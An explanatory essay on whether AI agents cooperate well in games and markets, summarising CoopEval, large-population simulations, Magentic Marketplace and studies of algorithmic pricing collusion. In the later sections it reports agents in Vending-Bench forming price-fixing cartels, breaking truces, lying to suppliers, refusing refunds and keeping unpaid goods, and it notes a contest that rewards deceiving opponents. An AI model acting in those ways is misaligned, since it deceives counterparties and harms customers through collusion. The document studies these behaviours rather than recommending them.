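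Organisers can reward quite different behaviour by changing how they score agents. ANAC's early contests gave separate prizes for the value an agent claimed and for the value both sides obtained together. In 2026 its league for bargaining with people named separate winners for individual advantage and for participants' ratings of the agents. The current challenge in its *Automated Negotiation League* rewards agents partly for how well they deceive their opponents.

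## Which lessons hold in populations of deployed AI agents?

In Axelrod's tournaments, each program played a whole match against the same opponent for known payoffs, and almost every entrant submitted only one program. A deployed agent working for a company or a shopper may meet a partner only once, under an account name that the partner's owner can replace. It may have to find out what a deal is worth. It may also face many agents that belong to the same owner or run on the same model.

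The Southampton teams showed what can happen when one owner controls many programs. Evidence about strangers, anonymity and unknown payoffs comes mainly from experiments with language models in 2025 and 2026.

### When partners change

In *CoopEval*, researchers compared repetition with three other rules that can make cooperation pay. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. All six had instructions to maximise their own points. They played one another in every combination in four games:

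- **Prisoner's dilemma**, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- **Public goods game**, with three players who share 1.5 points for each point contributed.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and both receive the lower one. If the prices differ, the lower bidder also gets a $2 bonus and the other pays a $2 penalty. Each player gains by going just below the other, which leads step by step down to $2.
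- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the return. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate, but if the second player keeps the return, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

With no extra rules, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

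Under repetition, the same players stayed together and could see the last three rounds. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Under reputation, the chance of another round was the same, but players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent record. One version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

A mediator is a third party that moves for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan might be to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Two players who delegate get 2 points each, while a player who refuses gets at most 1 if the other delegates. Delegating is also safe, because the mediator defects against a player who hasn't delegated.

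Under a contract, players pay one another depending on their moves. Suppose each player agrees to pay the other 2 points for defecting. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 − 2 = 1 point and the cooperator earns 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1. Cooperation now earns more whatever the other player does.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves, voted on the proposals and decided whether to use the winning one. The researchers proved that all these rules allow an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates, although the rules that depend on future rounds need another round to be likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the proof does not show which rule will work best in practice.

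The table gives average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Rule | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
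| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models lost about half the gains from repetition when they changed partners, even though they had access to each new partner's record. Giving them more information reduced the gains further. The models also cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though that weakens the incentive to protect a reputation. They seem to have interpreted partners' records poorly, or at least not to have treated their own as an asset.

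The models' treatment of newcomers suggests a further problem for systems without lasting identities. In the reputation condition, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. If agents could change their names, a defector would gain by starting again, and even a reliable cooperator might. This comparison is imperfect because partners lacked a history mainly in the first round, when everyone was new.

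Contracts and mediators worked better partly because one good proposal could help everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, as did 94% in the public goods game. Weaker models sometimes failed to use a good proposal. GPT-4o, for example, often did not delegate to the mediator and averaged only 0.24 under mediation.

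Contracts did not benefit all models equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if every player had cooperated, which is possible because contracts can move points from one player to another. Claude averaged 0.56, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice". A high average across agents can therefore hide poor results for some of their owners.

### Why selection helped

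In a one-shot dilemma, selection usually favours defectors. In the games with no extra rule, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, disappeared. The mechanisms reversed this by making cooperation earn the most. With a mediator like the one described above, a model that doesn't delegate earns 1 point instead of the 2 it could have had. It becomes less common, and the models that delegate meet one another more often. Repetition works similarly, as it did for Tit for Tat in Axelrod's evolutionary tournament.

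The encouraging result comes from selection among only six existing models, with no new strategies that might have exploited the survivors. Each combination of models, game and rule ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single match-up. The researchers also could not apply the selection test to reputation, the rule that most resembles a market of strangers, because the scores there came from a changing mix of partners.

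### Hundreds of agents

The *CoopEval* games had two or three players, but many shared resources have far more users. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI assistants sharing an online service, which slows down for everyone if too many use it heavily. In a similar case, programs collecting training data for language models have already sent so many requests to some small code-hosting sites that the sites went down.

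Willis and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies in plain language and then translated them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half asked for a selfish one. The models produced 9,216 strategies for three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In a public goods game, the group shares double the amount that its members contribute.
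- In a game of collective risk, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group cooperates, and anyone who doesn't cooperate keeps 1 point.
- In a game about a common resource, players choose between restrained and intensive harvesting, and a depleted stock recovers only if enough players hold back.

Players could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, so they could not reward or punish a particular player the way Tit for Tat does in a two-player game.

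To simulate selection, the researchers created 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After their agents had played, each user compared scores with another user chosen at random and sometimes copied the other's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if the scores were equal and rose to 73% at the largest possible difference. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run. In the table, 0% is the lowest total payoff a group could get and 100% is the highest.

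| Game | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Results were poor in the large groups in all three games. Even the 23% for collective risk is no better than it would have been if everyone had always defected, which would give 24%. (The lowest possible total comes when the group just misses its target and the contributions are wasted.)

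The population had 512 users in both cases, so the number of agents sharing each game made the difference. One reason is that contributing in the public goods game returns less to the contributor in a larger group. A player who contributes a point gets back 2/n of a point in a group of n, which is a net loss of half a point in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues suggest another reason why larger groups are more likely to do badly. Some small groups consist entirely of collective agents by chance, and their high scores encourage other users to copy them. If half the agents are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective, but a group of 64 almost never will. The results depended on how strongly users favoured higher scores, but larger groups remained more likely to do badly.

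The models also differed. In the public goods game, groups of selfish Gemini strategies still cooperated fairly well, while groups of selfish GPT strategies earned close to the lowest possible payoff. This is a risk when many owners use the same model, because its tendencies then affect the whole group. Selection favoured GPT over the safer Gemini, with 73% of users in groups of 64 ending up with GPT and 18% with Gemini.

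These were small, inexpensive models using little reasoning, and their strategies could not change during a game. Stronger agents that could talk to one another might do better. But the selfish strategies spread because they earned more for their users, not through any misunderstanding of the game, and better reasoning does not remove that incentive.

### When agents must find out what is on offer

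Agents in a market also have to discover prices and qualities that a tournament would give them in advance. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets for restaurant meals and home contractors, with a language model acting for each of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions and paid for one of their offers.

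An order was worth twice its usual price to the customer if it included every item and feature they wanted, and nothing otherwise. For example, if the right meal usually costs $11, it is worth $22 to the customer, and paying $10 for it produces a gain of $12. Paying $8 for a meal from a restaurant without the parking the customer asked for produces a loss of $8.

When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total gains close to the maximum. Results were worse when agents had to write their own searches. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced customers' total gains, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, so the longer lists did not lead them to compare businesses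 thoroughly.

The models also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. A business with such customers has more reason to answer quickly than to improve its food or lower its price. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may search better. The experiment still shows that a market can serve customers badly even when their agents are cooperative and no seller deliberately exploits them.

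### When cooperation harms customers

In the dilemmas above, cooperation benefits everyone in the game. But a game between sellers often affects customers, who are not playing it. Suppose two sellers each pay $1 for a bottle of water and charge either $3 or $2.50. A hundred customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split equally if the prices match.

| | Other seller charges $3 | Other seller charges $2.50 |
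|---|---|---|
| Charge $3 | $100 | $0 |
| Charge $2.50 | $150 | $75 |

The figures are the row seller's profits, and they form a prisoner's dilemma. If both sellers cooperate by charging $3, together they earn $50 more than if both charge $2.50, and customers pay that $50. A reciprocal strategy that responds to each price cut with another can therefore help sellers keep prices high.

Pricing programs can learn to collude without being instructed to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms set prices above the competitive level in a repeated game. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that simulated firms that used language models and remembered earlier rounds divided markets among themselves without exchanging messages.

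Real markets provide some support. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in local markets with two competitors. The study found that profit margins rose when both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Another researcher found patterns of automatic price changes on Amazon that were consistent with tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an agreement. Such patterns do not prove how the programs chose their prices, but the petrol result is hard to explain by one firm becoming more efficient.

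Agents that can write to one another may also form open cartels. In *Vending-Bench 2*, made by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the "Arena" version, several models have machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel there.

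Later models varied widely in how often they colluded. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in the company's internal business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times but never did. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in those games either.

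TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. A seller that breaks such a truce defects against its fellow cartel members, but customers may benefit from the lower price. A benchmark that simply counted kept promises would give the seller a lower score even when customers gained from the broken truce.

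Some conditions that make useful cooperation difficult also protect customers by hindering collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, in both theory and laboratory experiments. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that it is also harder when agents differ in patience, because the less patient agent has more reason to cut its price for a quick profit. Making agents better at recognising and rewarding loyal partners could therefore help them maintain a cartel as well as a shared resource.

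### Dispositions or institutions?

People who want agents to cooperate well can try to change the agents or the rules they interact under. The Arena results are good evidence that agents' dispositions matter. The game did not prevent collusion, and Opus 5 colluded in every run, but Opus 5.5 never did. The two models faced different rivals, which may explain part of the difference, but Opus 5.5 repeatedly considered colluding and decided against it.

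A model with a good disposition in one respect could still behave badly in others. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers about competing prices and refused to give customers refunds. Good behaviour also did not always carry over to the next model. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had not paid for.

Owners may also abandon well-behaved agents if those agents earn less, though it is not clear whether they do. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that colluded less than its predecessors and made less money. But GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games without colluding. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 when each ran a business alone, with no rivals to collude with, so its refusal to join cartels cannot explain that gap. The simulations by Willis and colleagues suggest that where selfish agents do earn more,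 they will spread as users copy what succeeds.

*CoopEval* points out the main argument for institutions: training or prompting agents to be cooperative works only if developers and users choose to do it. The mechanisms it tested worked with models given selfish instructions, and the models usually explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs. Willis and colleagues also call for institutions, such as reputation systems and limits on what agents can do, but did not test any.

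However, the mechanisms had ideal conditions, in which every contract was automatically enforced, mediators always followed their plans, and nobody could lie about a move. Large groups would add another difficulty. Suppose a mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates, and each agent independently fails to delegate 1% of the time. All the agents will delegate 98% of the time in a group of two, but only 53% in a group of 64. The mediator could cooperate even when a few agents don't delegate, but then some agents could profit by not delegating.

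Laws have a similar weakness if nobody enforces them. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, and later moved towards similar coordination anyway. The simulation had no regulator to penalise this.

On the present evidence, institutions matter more than good dispositions for keeping cooperation profitable among agents, because good dispositions alone may not survive competition. But an institution designed only by its participants can harm everyone else. In the example of the two water sellers, a contract that made each pay the other $80 for charging $2.50 would make $3 the more profitable price whatever the rival did. *CoopEval* warns about such collusion. Customers would need either rules that take their interests into account or agents that refuse to sign such contracts.
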